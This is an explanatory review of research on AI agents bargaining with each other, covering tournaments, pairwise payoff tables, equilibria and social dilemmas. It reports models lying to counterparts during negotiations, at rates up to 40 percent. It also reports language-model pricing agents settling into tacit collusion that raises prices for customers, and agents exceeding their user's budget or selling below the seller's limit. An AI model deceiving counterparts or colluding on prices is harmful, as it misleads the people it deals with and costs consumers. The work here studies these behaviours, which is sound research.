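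### Why aggressive instructions had no clear effect in Anthropic's market

In Anthropic's staff market, agents told to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better results, but the sample may have been too small to show an effect. In the chair negotiations, 50 points of dominance were worth $4 a deal, or 5 percent of the surplus. Even if the surplus in a typical $20 deal in Anthropic's market was as large as the price, 5 percent would be $1, well within the margin of error of Anthropic's estimates. The competition had 38,612 negotiations in each of the final scenarios, enough to detect small effects, but dominance had no clear effect on average takings in three of its four scenarios. The two sets of results may therefore not conflict.

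The instructions also differed in strength. Anthropic took its instructions from short interviews, while competitors in the other experiment wrote and tested full prompts about how to bargain, and the model was told to rely only on those prompts. Claude may also be less willing than GPT-4o-mini to act ruthlessly, though neither experiment tested this.

Sorting instructions into aggressive and other can miss most of what makes one prompt better than another. Even the finer scores for warmth and dominance explain only about 0.2 percent of the variation in takings from the chair, roughly a tenth of what the agent's identity explains. The large differences that Imas and colleagues found between prompt authors are therefore compatible with finding no effect of aggressive instructions.

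The market may also have weakened the effect. In the competition, an agent whose counterpart walked away got only its fallback. In Anthropic's market, a seller who drove off one buyer could wait for another, so a cold manner may have hurt the seller less. Curhan similarly tells Walsh that warmth might not always help, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it.

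## Tournaments that rank models by bargaining results

Every agent in the prompt competition ran on the same model, so the results ranked people's instructions. Other tournaments rank models by giving every agent the same instructions. This ranking is useful to anyone who must choose an agent without knowing which one it will face. The evidence so far also supports this approach, because it suggests that two models seldom behave differently with each other than they do with other models. If that holds, a model's average result against a wide range of rivals should predict how well it will do against a new one.

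### Thirteen models in business-school exercises

The most thorough of these rankings is PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues built from the exercises of a negotiation course. They screened 326 models and kept 13 for the final field. One screening test was a house sale in which no deal was possible, because the buyer wanted to redevelop the site and the seller would not allow that at any price. A model had to recognise this and walk away. The study collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents, plus 167 sessions with business students.

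The ranking comes from three exercises. A homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of clearing storm debris. A recruiter and a candidate negotiate seven terms of a job. An inventor licenses a health compound to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve the compound. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so both can gain by shifting money from the upfront payment to the bonus. In a hypothetical case where the inventor put the chance of approval at 60 percent and the firm put it at 20 percent, the inventor would value a $10 million bonus at $6 million, while the firm would expect it to cost $2 million on average.

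Every model negotiated with every other model six times in each role of each exercise. Each model took part in 432 negotiations, enough to estimate its average share of the surplus to within 2 or 3 percentage points. GPT-5 had the highest average share, at 58 percent, and ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest, at 40 percent.

GPT-5 also did well against the students. It took 60 percent of the surplus when buying a small property from them, but the students were always the sellers, so part of that lead could come from the role. In the job negotiation, where the two sides switched roles, the students got 54 percent, which is close enough to half to be chance. The students had just finished a semester's course and had extra coaching for this kind of exercise.

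### One skill for each model

The ranking does not use these average shares directly. Zhu and colleagues fitted an equation that also allows for roles and speaking order:

A's share − B's share = *g*(skill of A − skill of B + speaking order + role) + error

The function *g* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted difference between −100 and +100 percentage points. The equation uses all the negotiations at once, so their order does not affect the ranking.

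The role term measures how much easier it is to be, for example, the recruiter than the candidate, and it is the same for every model. Each model has a single skill value for both roles, so Qwen3-Max, which was the best buyer and the worst seller among the three flagships in Liang and Xu's experiment, would look unremarkable. Like the equation behind Anthropic's price estimates, this equation has no term for a particular pair of models.

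Each skill's margin of error describes the uncertainty in a model's overall standing, not how far a single pairing departs from it. The published skills are also hard to turn into forecasts. GPT-5 leads ERNIE-4.5 by 0.0062 in the main ranking. According to the equation, their shares should differ by about 0.3 percentage points when they meet, which is inconsistent with their average shares of 58 and 40 percent. The published skills must be on a different scale from the equation, though this does not affect their order.

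Counting failed negotiations as zero would also leave the ranking mostly unchanged, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached a deal in only 84 percent of its negotiations, would drop from ninth to eleventh place. The current averages evidently don't count failures as zero, because the mean of the thirteen models' average shares is almost exactly 50 percent.

### Differences behind the ranking

The table gives results for six of the thirteen models. The efficiency figures come from a separate job negotiation in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

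| Model | Average share (%) | Rank with several issues | Rank on price alone | Efficiency with its copy (%) | Lie rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 | 3 | 1 | 96 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 2 | 7 | 95 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 1 | 11 | 80 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 52 | 6 | 3 | 94 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 8 | 4 | 92 | 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 41 | 13 | 8 | 78 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 took 45 percent of the surplus when haggling over the debris and about 59 percent in the other two exercises, the latter calculated by subtraction. Its overall rank of fourth doesn't reflect either result. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between the haggling ranking and the ranking on the other two exercises is 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of that disagreement is noise, because several models in the middle are too close to separate. A single haggling exercise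 also may not represent haggling in general.

Opus also created less value when bargaining with a copy of itself than pairs of students did, even though it was the best of the thirteen at claiming value in negotiations over several issues. The rating could not reflect this weakness because it uses only the difference between two shares. A model that takes 60 percent of a small surplus scores the same as one that takes 60 percent of a large surplus.

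A ranking also depends on the software around the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the tournament after giving every agent tools for tracking the other side's interests and planning its next move. In the ranking by average share, Grok-3-mini rose from eleventh to sixth and Opus fell from fourth to seventh. Opus may not have bargained worse, since its rivals also had the tools.

Gemini 3 Pro lied far more often than Grok 4, and a firm that wants to keep its suppliers may prefer the more honest agent, whatever its rank. Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that an agent that always lied would take only about 3 percentage points more from one that never did. Models lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because the other side cannot check a story about costs or a rival quote. The lying rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6 percent with several issues to 47 percent with price alone.

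The models' ranking did not follow their calculation accuracy either. GPT-4.1 scored 5 percent on accuracy but took 48 percent of the surplus on average, while o4-mini-high scored 96 percent and took 41 percent.

### The Yale analysis, pair by pair

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* described new research on which of five leading models does better when two agents bargain. It doesn't name the paper or the models, but the university, the number of models and the number of negotiations all match the study that Bergemann and colleagues published in April, so that study is almost certainly the source. The study gives the buyer's share and the deal rate for all 25 combinations of models, so it can be used to test whether one score per model is enough.

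The test uses a linear version of PieArena's equation, in which each model has one score and a buyer's share rises with its own score and falls equally with the seller's. The table shows how much of the variation in average buyer share this explains, how much more is explained by giving each model a separate score for each role, and how much is left as interaction. It also includes results from the same test on the two sets of cross-pairings from Liang and Xu.

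| Models | One score per model (%) | Added by separate buyer and seller scores (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models trading household goods | 87 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 86 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 11 | 88 | 1 |

(Rounding takes the first row slightly above 100.)

A single score works very well for the Yale models and the two OpenAI models, because the better buyers in those groups were mostly the better sellers too. It fails for the three flagships because Qwen's results were lopsided. These figures measure the scores' fit to the results used to calculate them, so forecasts for new pairings would be somewhat less accurate.

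Even for the Yale models, the single score doesn't capture how results differ when a model bargains with its own copy. The two scores cancel out, so the predicted buyer's share is always 37 percent. The actual share ranges from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

The differences between pairs were more serious in listings where no deal could benefit both sides. Each pair negotiated 200 of these. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Neither did so with any of the other four buyers. DeepSeek-V3, which gave away the largest share of the surplus as a seller, sold to o3 below its limit only once, and o3 never did when selling to a copy of itself.

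Interaction accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in these loss-making sales, compared with 2 percent for the buyer shares. This is the clearest pairing effect in the Yale data. Something in o3's bargaining led some sellers but not others to sell at a loss, and neither o3's rank as a buyer nor the sellers' own ranks would have predicted which ones. A firm that tested GPT-4.1 as a seller against only the four models other than o3 would have concluded that it never sold at a loss when it should have walked away.

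### When the stronger agent takes more

Testing whether generally more capable models bargain better requires a measure of capability that doesn't come from the bargaining results themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used LMArena ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two chatbots' answers. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which the agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget.

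More capable agents raised joint efficiency and also took more from weaker ones, so upgrading one side's agent can leave the other side worse off even when the total grows. Suppose two weak agents achieve 80 units out of a possible 100 and split them evenly. One side then upgrades its agent, the pair achieves all 100, and the stronger agent takes 65. The weaker agent's owner now gets 35 units instead of 40. In this example, the upgrade helps both sides only if the weaker agent keeps more than 40 percent of the new total.

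The size of the capability gap is a property of the pair, because no agent has a gap by itself. Yet a gap need not produce an interaction. If the stronger agent's advantage is proportional to the gap, then

advantage = *k* × (capability of A − capability of B) = *k* × capability of A − *k* × capability of B

which is just an own effect and a counterpart effect.

An interaction appears if the stronger model's advantage does not grow steadily with the capability gap. Suppose that models have capabilities of 1, 2 or 3, and that the stronger one gains 10 units only when the gap is at least 2. Upgrading from 2 to 3 is then worth 10 units against a counterpart at 1 and nothing against a counterpart at 2. A single capability score for each model is still enough to predict every result if we know how the advantage depends on the gap. Single scores fail only when pairs with the same gap get different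 results. GPT-5.2's larger lead over GPT-5-mini against the weaker seller could be an interaction that single scores can predict.

Zhang and colleagues found that play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of models available at the time, which would fit a curve that bends. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was intense, more capable models did not always get better results, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help.

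Differences in capability affected results less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. One possible reason is that parties to a treaty can agree on terms between their two proposals, such as a moderate cut in emissions, whereas an indivisible item must go to one side. Another is that being able to refuse to sign gives a party some protection from a cleverer counterpart. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require changing one rule of a game at a time.

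An earlier study of consumer purchases, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), found the same advantage for stronger agents. Models with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than in a negotiation between equally strong agents, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

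These two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a fraction of the price and the other a fraction of the profit. For a phone that costs a shop $800 and sells for $1,000, a 2 percent change in price is $20, or 10 percent of the shop's profit. Still, the seller's model seems to have mattered more than the buyer's. When the buyer was always GPT-3.5, changing the seller altered the average discount by as much as 14.9 percent, while discounts varied relatively little between buyer models.

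"Compared with equals" is also ambiguous, because the baseline could be either model paired with its own copy. In the Yale data, DeepSeek-V3 got 22.5 percent of the surplus when it bought from o3. That is 10 points less than o3 got when buying from its own copy, a difference that comes from replacing the buyer. It is also 26 points less than DeepSeek-V3 got when buying from its own copy, which comes from replacing the seller. An average over equal pairs mixes the loss from having a weak agent with the loss from facing a strong one.

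Some losses in the consumer study came from an agent's own mistakes rather than the other side's strength. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone with a list price of $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A better negotiator might have got a lower price, but an agent that kept to the budget would have turned down the deal.

### Competing for someone to deal with

These tournaments assign each agent a counterpart, but in an open market an agent must also get somebody to choose it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which nine kinds of program negotiated for shippers and carriers. They ranged from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each program bargained with everybody on the other side at once, and a matching procedure then decided which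 of the agreed deals went ahead.

No program led in every market and role. One that had learned only from isolated two-party negotiations beat all eight rivals as a carrier when carriers were scarce. But when shippers were scarce, it found a match in only 16 percent of negotiations, compared with 62 percent in a balanced market. A program's rank can therefore depend on how many others are competing for the same business. The study compares rivals on the same side, such as two carriers, so it doesn't show whether a particular carrier did unusually well with a particular shipper.

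The researchers also entered nine language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models clearly lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. They are much smaller than the leading language models, and the hardware also put them at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match only 2.5 percent of the time because it could not answer within 90 seconds on the researchers' computer.

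### How much capability predicts

Capability predicts bargaining results well when the gap between models is wide. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 3.7 times the surplus efficiency of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a program that made fixed concessions.

A model's tier is also a better guide to how much surplus a pair creates than to who gets it. When Liang and Xu paired models with copies of themselves, tier accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in efficiency that their experimental factors could explain. It accounted for at most 10 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, where patience was the dominant factor. However, self-pairing hides much of a model's advantage because its copy has the same advantage.

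The order among models of similar standing is hard to predict. In PieArena, GPT-5 ranked first and the newer GPT-5.2 ranked sixth, while o4-mini-high, a reasoning model, ranked below the older GPT-4.1.

Training for bargaining can also make up for a lack of general capability. Bergemann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. With failed talks counted as zero, the small model's share when buying from GPT-4.1 rose from 16 to 35 percent, close to the 37 percent GPT-4.1 got against a copy of itself. The same training lowered a larger Qwen model's share as a seller from 38 to 29 percent, because it held out for better prices and closed only half its deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded the models for closing deals, lowered the small model's share as a buyer to 14 percent.

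General capability does not fully predict how the surplus is divided. The rest therefore depends mostly on how a model has learned to bargain and which role it has. The particular pair of models affects failed deals and loss-making sales more than it affects the division of the surplus.

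## Payoff tables and which strategies survive in a population

A tournament average measures how an agent performs against a fixed set of counterparts. But people may switch to agents that earn more, which changes the counterparts everyone faces. An agent whose high average comes from a few easy counterparts could lose its lead once the owners of those counterparts replace them. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for working out where this switching would end.

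### From a payoff table to an equilibrium

Researchers simulate every pairing of agents many times, as in a round robin, and enter each agent's average result in a table. They then treat the table as a game, often called a meta-game, in which each player's move is to choose an agent. A user picks a row without knowing which column the other side will pick.

In this hypothetical table, three agents divide ten units between them, and some talks fail. Each entry is the number of units that the agent in that row receives.

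| Agent | Against tough | Against fair | Against weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Fair | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Weak | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |

The tough agent has the highest average payoff. But anyone using a weak agent would gain by switching to the fair agent, which earns more than the weak one against every counterpart. Once the weak agents are gone, the fair agent also earns more than the tough one against both remaining counterparts (3 rather than 2, and 5 rather than 4). Switching stops when everyone uses the fair agent, because nobody can then gain by changing alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be a mixture of strategies. The hard and soft bargainers from the first example settle at 40 percent hard and 60 percent soft, where both types earn 4.2 units.

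The last step is to score each agent against the equilibrium population instead of the original field. An agent's regret is how much less a user would get by sending it into that population instead of one of the agents already there. The tough agent has a regret of 1 unit, even though it had the highest average score against the original field.

An equilibrium can change the ranking of the agents only if the table contains interactions. Without them, the gap between two agents is the same against every counterpart, so no mixture of counterparts can reverse it. Liang and Xu's three flagship models come close to having no interactions. Qwen3-Max is the best choice for every buyer, and GPT-5.2 is the best choice for sellers facing Qwen buyers, though its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be due to chance. Both choices can be read from the full table without equilibrium analysis.

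### Language models dividing items

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied the method to agents that divide a set of items, with each side valuing the items in its own way. They tested nine language model variants, programs trained by reinforcement learning, and some simple fixed rules.

The agents in equilibrium were judged by regret, by the total value the two sides received, and by whether either side would rather have had the other's items. The last two measures can conflict. If one agent values a book at 6 and a hat at 4, and the other values them at 5 and 3, the total is highest when the first agent takes both, but the second then gets nothing and would rather have the first's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o struck the best balance between total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit.

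A rigid rule called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Including such extreme counterparts is useful because a tournament among language models alone might have no agent this inflexible. The weaknesses count as an interaction effect only if Gemini and Claude did worse against Tough than their other results would predict.

The researchers also varied how much strategic guidance the prompts contained. More guidance reduced blatant mistakes, so a model's place in the table depends partly on its prompt. To see how much chance could affect the results, they used bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the recorded bargains and repeating the analysis on each. Chance matters more for an equilibrium than for an average, because a small change in one payoff can remove an agent from the equilibrium. The models are now old, so their ranking is of little use to someone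 choosing an agent today.

### Pricing programs that meet as strangers

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) contains a full payoff table for a different kind of encounter, in which two firms sell competing products and a program sets each firm's price. The programs exchange no offers or messages, and each program's only information about the other is its past prices.

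Most of these programs are not language models. They use Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged last. It picks the price with the highest estimate and then corrects that estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round − old estimate)

The learning rate *α* sets how fast the program adapts. At 0.5 it moves halfway towards the latest evidence in one round, and at 0.005 it moves half a percent of the way.

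Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of programs until their prices settled. They then sorted the programs by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent that played the best possible reply to it.

| Label | Starting behaviour |
|---|---|
| RD (random) | Untrained |
| LC (less colluding) | Earned little with its partner, moderately hard to exploit |
| C (colluding) | Earned a lot with its partner, easy to exploit |
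| RC (robustly colluding) | Earned a lot with its partner and against the best reply |

The number after a label is the learning rate, so C 0.05 is a program that learned to collude, is easy to exploit and adapts at a moderate speed.

Programs that had not trained together then played each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. A firm earns 0.22 a round if both charge the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price. C 0.05 earned 0.31 against RD 0.5 but only 0.23 against one of the RC programs. It got 75 percent of the extra profit from full collusion in the first pairing and 8 percent in the second.

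Most of this range is a counterpart effect. All ten strategies in the table earned their best result against RD 0.5, and nearly all did badly against the slowest RC program. If the 100 averages are split in the same way as the buyer shares, the counterpart accounts for more than four fifths of the variation, the strategy itself for about 6 percent and the interaction for roughly a tenth. Some of that tenth comes from rounding, since the table gives only two decimal places. Without the interaction, the strategy and counterpart effects predict 0.30 and 0.24 for C 0.05's two extreme results.

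With so little interaction, the average and the equilibrium mostly agree. C 0.5 has the highest average, and both firms using it is an equilibrium. But the two measures differ sharply in another test, where half the programs started with pessimistic estimates, as if their rival would compete. Of the twelve strategies in this test, an optimistic C 0.5 narrowly had the highest average but came ninth against the equilibrium population, which consisted entirely of pessimistic RC programs that exploited it. Its high average came from playing against strategies that a rational firm would have stopped using.

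### Good for both sellers, bad for their customers

A payoff table for two sellers leaves out their customers, so collusion looks like a success. Under a demand curve that reproduces the profits of 0.22 and 0.34, a product that costs 1 to make sells for about 1.47 with competition and about 1.92 with a monopoly. Out of 100 potential customers, about 94 buy at the lower price and 73 at the higher one. At the higher price, the two firms together gain about 0.23 per potential customer, but potential customers lose an average of about 0.39 each, because some pay more and others no longer buy. Collusion between sellers therefore reduces total value, whereas a buyer and a seller increase it when they avoid a failed deal.

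Programs that trained together colluded best, getting more than 80 percent of the extra profit with little or no further learning. When Luo and colleagues paired programs with strangers and switched off learning, most pairs earned less than the competitive profit. The programs were of the same kind and only the match had changed, so their separate effects can't explain the drop in profit. This is an interaction in the strict sense, and a much clearer one than any in the tables of buyer shares. Luo and colleagues also suggest that rivals who reach high prices with hardly any adjustment may have coordinated beforehand, which could help regulators.

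The same study tested language models in a shorter game, with 50 rounds and four possible prices. GPT-5-mini, with no record of earlier play and no advice on strategy, charged the competitive price unless the game started at collusive prices. A second version had a record of playing against an RC program. A third had a record of playing against tit-for-tat, a rule that copies the other side's last move, and advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The second and third versions both earned close to the monopoly profit with their own copies and with each other.

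Choosing either version was an equilibrium. The plain version could exploit the one trained on tit-for-tat, but a firm would earn more by cooperating with it. So firms could end up with colluding agents, without any agreement, by picking whichever setup earned the most. This result covers only six setups of one model, and the smaller GPT-5-nano usually went straight to the competitive price.

### Do cooperative models need each other?

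*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0.

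These payoffs have no interaction effect, since 2 − 0 − 3 + 1 = 0. A cooperator earns 1 unit less than a defector would against any counterpart. Self-pairing would still rank the cooperative model first, as it did the soft bargainer, although the cooperative model's user would always gain by switching to a selfish one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, cooperated about half the time, while the other five nearly always defected. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 units, and the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. If GPT-4o had cooperated at random half the time and the others had always defected, it would have averaged 0.67 and they would have averaged 1.17.

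Changing the rules also changes what a cooperator gets from each counterpart. In one case, the players meet repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, and a cooperator stops cooperating for good once the other side defects. In the other, both sides sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 units. The table gives the average payoff per round in each case.

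| Rules | Cooperator meets cooperator | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Defector meets defector | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated game | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Contract | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the repeated game, an agent does better by cooperating only if its counterpart also cooperates. Compared with defecting, cooperating earns 0.6 more against a cooperator and 0.2 less against a defector. Under the contract, a cooperator gets 2 and a defector gets 1 regardless of the counterpart's strategy.

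In the experiments, the models had to propose and vote on their own contracts. Tewolde and colleagues also tested mediators, to which players can hand over their decisions, and reputation, where partners change every round but players can see one another's past behaviour.

A simulation of users switching between models started with equal numbers of each model and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs gain a larger share of the population. The scores below cover all four games. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

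| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's past only) | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation (also the past of earlier partners) | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selfish models drive out the cooperative one and everyone's payoff falls slightly. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection pressure raises the total payoff almost to its maximum. Contracts also work better than repetition in the original mixed population, as expected if they make cooperation depend less on the counterpart. The poor results for reputation suggest that models had difficulty cooperating with a stream of new partners, even when they had access to each partner's past behavior.

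A high average in a mixed population could again come from counterparts that would not last. In the public goods game, where three players decide whether to pay into a common pool, the small Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 under contracts, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 each player gets when everyone defects. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. After switching, Qwen's payoff fell to 1.47, just behind GPT-5.2 and a version of Gemini 3 Flash at 1.50. In one run, Qwen fell from second-best to second-worst. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so the totals are more reliable than the position of any one model.

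### Which equilibrium, and who is choosing

The same payoff table can have several equilibria. In the repeated game above, cooperators earn more than defectors if they make up over a quarter of the population, and less below that share. Everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both equilibria, and the starting mix determines which one the population reaches. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of six models, but a market that began with mostly selfish agents might never become cooperative.

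Luo and colleagues also found more than one equilibrium. In one, both firms used C 0.5 and got about 70 percent of the extra profit from collusion, while in another, a mixture of C 0.5 and RC programs, they got about 50 percent. The researchers scored strategies against the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't predict which equilibrium real firms would reach.

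The result also depends on which strategies the researchers enter. When Luo and colleagues added learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7 to the C and RC families and left out the other strategies, they found an equilibrium that no longer included C 0.5. It contained only RC programs, and collusion was around 40 percent. Untrained Q-learning was a poor choice against other Q-learning programs, but it entered the equilibrium when the rivals used UCB, a learning rule that favours prices it has tried less often. A new model could likewise upset an equilibrium among existing models, even if none of them changed.

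When one firm could make the product for 0.8 and the other for 1, the lower-cost firm did best with competitive programs, and collusion broke down.

Agents may not play equilibrium strategies themselves. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language models tended to cooperate instead of settling into the Nash equilibria of two standard games, one about sharing a network and one about how much rival firms produce. Fairness was central to the models' reasoning. This matters less for a meta-game, whose entries record what the agents actually did, but it means researchers can't fill in the table from theory.

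Replicator dynamics also rests on an assumption that is harder to defend, that users notice which agents earn more and switch to them. In Anthropic's staff market, people who had a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another showed no clear preference for the strong one's results, even after seeing both. Users may also choose an agent for its price, or because it comes with software they already have. The payoffs in *CoopEval* leave out the cost of running each model, and Qwen3-30B, which did poorly overall, was the cheapest of the six.

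## Why the same agent behaves differently with different counterparts

A payoff table shows what each pair of agents earns but doesn't explain why the amounts differ. The simplest reason an agent behaves differently with different counterparts is that it responds to their offers and messages. This alone produces a counterpart effect, and it also produces an interaction if some agents respond more strongly than others.

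Opening offers illustrate the difference. Suppose that a buyer has a target price in mind, and that the seller's opening price pulls the final price part of the way towards it:

final price = target + *w* × (opening − target)

Psychologists call this pull anchoring, and *w* measures its strength. In a hypothetical market, one seller opens at $100 and another at $120. If *w* is 0.5 for every buyer, the higher opening raises the price each buyer pays by $10, which is only a counterpart effect. If *w* is 0.5 for one buyer and 0.1 for another, the higher opening raises the first buyer's price by $10 and the second's by $2, and the $8 difference is an interaction.

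In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and haggled with six types of supplier. The share of the bargaining range that buyers kept varied by about 0.20 between models but only 0.05 between supplier types, which suggests a large own effect and a small counterpart effect. Yet a model's rank shifted by up to 13 places between supplier types. That may be an interaction, but with 18 scores so close together, small chance differences could also move a model several places.

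### Opening prices and concessions

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, the model and the warranty, and they randomly varied how much each term mattered to each agent. They scored the result for each agent from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

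| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

Giving the seller this information raised the buyer's score, but the scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's score hardly changes (0.57 without the information and 0.56 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score on completed deals, by 0.07, and did not help the seller.

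The sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

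These effects show almost no interaction. For the buyer's score, the difference between differences is

0.650 − 0.666 − 0.719 + 0.729 = −0.006

and for the seller's score it is +0.023, which could easily be chance. Informing the seller had about the same effect whether or not the buyer was also informed.

The researchers also tried to make agents trade more deliberately by requiring them to name, before each offer, something to give up and something to ask for in return. This did not make deals more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories to get the allowance back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's would have undone the buyer's.

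In 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side placed on price barely did. This fits anchoring, but the researchers did not set the opening prices. An agent that opens high may also hold out for more later, so the opening could predict the final price without causing it.

The supply-chain experiment has a similar problem. Liang and Xu found that final terms followed the buyer's opening offer more closely than the seller's. When the seller opened, the correlation between opening and final terms was 0.38 for the payment and 0.16 for the quantity. But only the buyer knew the level of demand, which affects both the buyer's first offer and the best final order. The stronger correlation for buyers may therefore reflect this knowledge as well as anchoring.

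If anchoring is at work, it is probably about equally strong in the three flagship models, since the effects of Gemini's aggressive openings and Qwen's lenient selling were additive.

### When ignorance helps

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied what agents knew about each other's limits. Five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time. They had a deal once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and they traded at the midpoint. An uninformed agent knew only the range in which the other side's limit lay. These are the buyer's shares in percent, averaged over the five models, with failed talks counted as zero:

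| | Seller knows the buyer's limit | Seller does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the seller's limit | 53.6 | 34.3 |
| Buyer does not know it | 64.6 | 47.6 |

The agent with less information got the better deal. Game theory usually predicts the opposite, because a better-informed agent can offer the other agent just enough to make it accept.

Opening offers help explain this. Suppose a rice seller will accept $1.65 and a buyer will pay $2.55, so an even split is $2.10. If both agents were informed and opened at the experiment's averages, the buyer would offer $1.76 and the seller would ask $2.44, making the midpoint $2.10. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 would offer about $1.39, which is less than this seller could accept. The informed seller would ask $2.39, making the midpoint $1.89. The uninformed buyer then concedes more than an informed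 one would, but the final price is still below the even split, at about $1.97.

Being uninformed raised the buyer's share by 11 points against an informed seller and 13 points against an uninformed one, so there was again hardly any interaction. This is partly because nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, which leaves less room for an interaction, as in the example of the hard and soft bargainers.

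The extreme openings also carried little risk here, because the two ranges never overlapped and a deal was always possible. In a market where some pairs have no surplus, an agent that opens beyond the other side's limit might lose more sales.

The effect of information on an agent's share can depend on the bargaining rules. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared bargains in which agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed with bargains in which they knew each other's exact limits. When one side made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse, knowing the exact limits raised a GPT-5.1 seller's share from 69 to 97 percent if it made the offer. If it had to respond, its share fell from 27 percent to almost nothing. With six messages instead of two, the seller's share under full information was 75 percent when it opened and 33 percent when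 it responded.

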